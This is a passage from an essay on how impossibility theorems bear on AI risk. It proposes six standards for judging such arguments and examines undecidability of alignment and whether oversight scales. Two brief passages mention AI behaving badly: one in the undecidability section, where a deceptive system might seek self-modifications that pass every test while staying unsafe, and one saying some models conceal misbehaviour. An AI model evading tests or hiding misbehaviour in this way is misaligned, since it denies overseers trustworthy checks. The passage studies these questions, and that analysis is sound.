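Grete Hermann criticized an assumption in John von Neumann's argument against hidden-variable theories in 1935, but few people noticed until John Bell made the same criticism in 1966. David Bohm had published a working hidden-variable theory in 1952. Some philosophers still defend von Neumann, arguing that his assumption merely defines the sum of two quantities that can't be measured together. Mermin and Schack reply that another of his assumptions already defines that sum, so this one is a claim that can be false.

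Dardashti (2021) argues in *No-Go Theorems* that an impossibility theorem in physics shows that a goal, some physical assumptions and the mathematics used to express them can't all be combined, but doesn't show which of the three to give up. Physicists have often given up the goal because the other two looked well established.

His main example is a theorem that Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula published in 1967. Physicists had hoped to unify the symmetries of space and time with the symmetries that relate different types of particle. The theorem showed that the two could coexist only as separate symmetries, and most work on the problem stopped. Within seven years, three groups with other aims had combined them in what physicists now call supersymmetry. Coleman and Mandula had listed five conditions but left out the one that mattered, which was that symmetries are expressed in a standard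 kind of algebra. The three groups used a more general kind.

Dardashti concludes that impossibility theorems are at first "best understood as go theorems", because they show researchers which assumptions to try changing. He chose theorems that physicists got around, so his cases can't show how often this happens. Bell's 1964 theorem, which excludes a narrower class of hidden-variable theories, still stands. But Dardashti's advice suits AI well, because AI developers, unlike physicists studying nature, can change the systems they are reasoning about.

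### Models that leave out the danger

A formal model can support conclusions only about things it contains. In a simple grid world, the designer states the goal in terms of the same squares the agent moves through, so the difficulty of describing human values doesn't arise. A model of chess leaves out actions off the board, such as bribing the referee. To capture the main worries about AI, a model would need to include people who can die, goals that are hard to specify and actions that its designer didn't foresee.

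Some researchers suspect that any model detailed enough to capture the danger from AI would be too complex to analyse. If they are right, proofs will be possible only for models too simple to show the danger. Researchers might still make progress by studying one part of the problem at a time, as they did with the Goodhart theorems, but they would then have to combine the parts informally. The lack of a convincing formal argument for AI risk would therefore be only weak evidence that the risk is small.

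### Six standards

The six standards below are a new proposal, not an established method. Nobody has tested whether people who use them make better forecasts.

1. State the theorem with its quantifiers, such as "for every program" or "there is an input". Programmers who dropped these words believed for decades that no tool could usefully prove termination.
2. List the conditions that real systems break, and check whether the proof uses them. Random-oracle proofs assume a function that no program can compute. Real hash functions are programs, and the attack published in 2025 exploited that difference.
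3. Ask whether the same step would prove something known to be false. The argument that nobody can create human-like AI by learning from data would also have shown that image recognition was infeasible.
4. Change one assumption and see whether the conclusion flips. In Thorstad's Dreamland example, replacing one shutdown state with 100 harmless ones reverses what most goals favour.
5. Remove the theorem and see what argument is left. Without Gödel's theorem, the case that chatbots will remain open to jailbreaks still has its best evidence, which is that attackers keep succeeding.
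6. Ask for a prediction about systems that exist now. Gao and colleagues' formula for the effects of optimising a proxy passed such a test, since it held far beyond the data they had fitted it to.

Often the quickest way to check an argument is to ask what else it would prove. *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (2025) concludes that debate between AI systems would be catastrophic because such debate requires universal approximation, the ability to match any continuous function as closely as one likes. Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials have this ability too. If the ability were enough for catastrophe, fitting a polynomial to a week's temperatures would also be dangerous.

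Yao argues that safe policies have "measure zero", which roughly means that a policy picked at random has no chance of being safe. In the same sense, a function picked at random has no chance of being addition, yet calculators add correctly because engineers don't pick functions at random. A defender may answer that safety differs from addition in some important way, but the argument would then depend on that difference, which people could examine.

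If changing an assumption reverses an argument's conclusion, the original conclusion may still be right, but the assumption needs its own evidence. Thorstad, building on Gallow's work, argues that showing AI systems will seek power in a dangerous way requires substantial assumptions about their design, training and motives. Someone with good evidence for those assumptions can accept that the conclusion depends on them.

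### "Alignment is undecidable, so it cannot be solved"

Gumbau Mezquita gives a careful version of the theorem behind this argument. He claims that no single procedure can judge every highly expressive AI system without mistakes while also always reaching an answer and finishing in a reasonable time. The claim doesn't cover a checker that may answer "don't know", or one that has to judge only a single system. He also proves that for every limited testing scheme that accepts correct evidence, some series of self-modifications passes every test while the system remains unsafe. A real system wouldn't necessarily go through that series, though a deceptive one might look for it.

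Real systems break several of the theorem's conditions. They have finite memory, and their developers can limit how they rewrite themselves, both of which weaken the argument. But the theorem also assumes an exact definition of safety, which nobody has, so the real problem is harder than the one in the theorem.

If "no procedure works for every system" implied "it cannot be done", nobody could verify an operating system kernel, but engineers have. Gumbau Mezquita adds that one AI can't solve the problem by supervising another, because an adequate supervisor would itself be a general AI and would need a supervisor too. But a checker doesn't always have to be as capable as what it checks. The proof-checking program Lean confirmed a proof of the polynomial Freiman-Ruzsa conjecture that it could not have found. Auditing everything an AI might do is a much bigger job than checking a proof, so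 supervisors may still need to be general, but that requires a separate argument.

The conclusion is nearly the opposite if developers can choose the system instead of having to judge an arbitrary one. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept the same theorem but propose starting from components that provably have a desired property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. This gives infinitely many systems guaranteed to have that property. For instance, a network that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat might output 1.3. A final step that forces every output to lie between 0 and 1 prevents this, whatever the rest of the network does. But this is a very simple property, and nobody has a comparable component that guarantees an AI will not harm people.

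A serious argument remains without the theorem. Neural networks are huge, nobody designs them to be easy to check, people can't fully define what they want, and some models conceal misbehaviour. These are reasons to expect alignment to be very difficult, but they don't show that it is impossible.

The argument's biggest weakness is that it yields no testable prediction. Gumbau Mezquita classifies any AI that could receive a lasting safety certificate as narrow, so certifying a very capable AI would not count against his claim about general AI. To make the claim testable, he could predict that nobody will verify a specific property of a network of a given size by a given date.

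What survives is useful advice to choose designs that people can check, and not to wait for a universal safety test.

### "Checking is easier than finding, so oversight will scale"

P ≠ NP means only that at least one problem with easily checked solutions cannot be solved quickly. The forecast depends on the much broader claim that, for nearly every piece of work an AI produces, people can tell whether it is good.

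One assumption of the mathematical argument is that the checker never makes mistakes, which isn't true of real oversight. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) replaces this assumption with two error rates, one for checks that pass a false claim and one for people who carry out a check wrongly. If these are at most 20 and 10 per cent, a false claim survives one round at most 30 per cent of the time, and five independent rounds at most about 0.2 per cent of the time. The extra rounds achieve little if the same misunderstanding affects every round.

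The conjecture also leaves out how much work there is to check. Suppose a report takes ten hours to write and one hour to check. One person can then check everything that ten colleagues write. If AI agents write 100 times as much, the same person can check only 1 per cent of it, even though each report still takes one hour to check. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents a model of this imbalance in which the share of work that people can verify eventually falls to zero. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no research on how people could oversee large volumes of AI output. It also found no documented case of a leading lab using scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) in production.

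The argument that checkers will keep up because checking is easier would also imply that code reviewers catch nearly all security holes, and they don't. Software companies have relied on review for decades and still release urgent security fixes. AI agents haven't removed the problem. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) describes users checking the agents' code by slow manual methods.

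AI systems could do the checking, but the result then depends on whether the checker shares the blind spots of the system it checks. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* warns that if it does, the amount of verified work may look stable while its real quality falls. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found that on a broad multiple-choice test, models of the same size from different families detected each other's errors as well as a much stronger model did. On trivia questions, a stronger checker did help. So a checker can sometimes work without being more capable than the system it checks, depending on the task.

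The argument would be almost as strong without P ≠ NP, because its support comes mainly from everyday experience and experiments. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), the evidence for debate is still mainly theoretical, while the evidence for checking an AI's reasoning step by step comes mostly from mathematics and programming, where each step often has a verifiable answer. Open-ended work often lacks such answers.

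This argument is more useful for making predictions than the one from undecidability, because its predictions could turn out to be false. If oversight scales, the share of deliberately planted flaws that reviewers catch per hour should not fall when a stronger model writes the work. Researchers could test this now. The closest existing result is discouraging, since oversight in Engels and colleagues' four games succeeded less often as the overseen model grew stronger. The argument is still a good reason to give AI systems tasks whose results people can demonstrate or measure.

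### Do such standards favour complacency?

Someone worried about AI might object that these standards are biased. On this view, it will always be hard to draw predictions about existing systems from arguments about unprecedented ones, so people who apply the standards will discount every warning until it is too late.

Only one of the six standards requires a prediction, and an argument that can't make one may still do well on the others. Russell's point that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead needs no theorem, has explicit assumptions and doesn't prove anything absurd. The standards also count against reassuring arguments, including the argument about checking and the claim that computational hardness will keep AI weak. Discounting an argument returns people to the risk estimate they would have had without it, which may be far from zero.

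The objection is partly right, though. People who expect AI to go well often extrapolate from current trends and cite no theorem, so standards for borrowed arguments never apply to their reasoning. Anyone who applies the standards to warnings should ask similar questions about the extrapolation, such as which conditions it needs and whether the same reasoning would have missed earlier surprises. Few people in 2019 would have predicted the AI of 2026 by extending the trends they knew.

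How strong an argument must be before anyone acts on it depends on the action. Thorstad thinks the unprecedented international concern about AI should rest on a correspondingly strong argument. That standard is reasonable for drastic measures such as banning a technology. But requiring companies to report serious incidents imposes little burden, and a government could justify it with an argument that has only a modest chance of being right.
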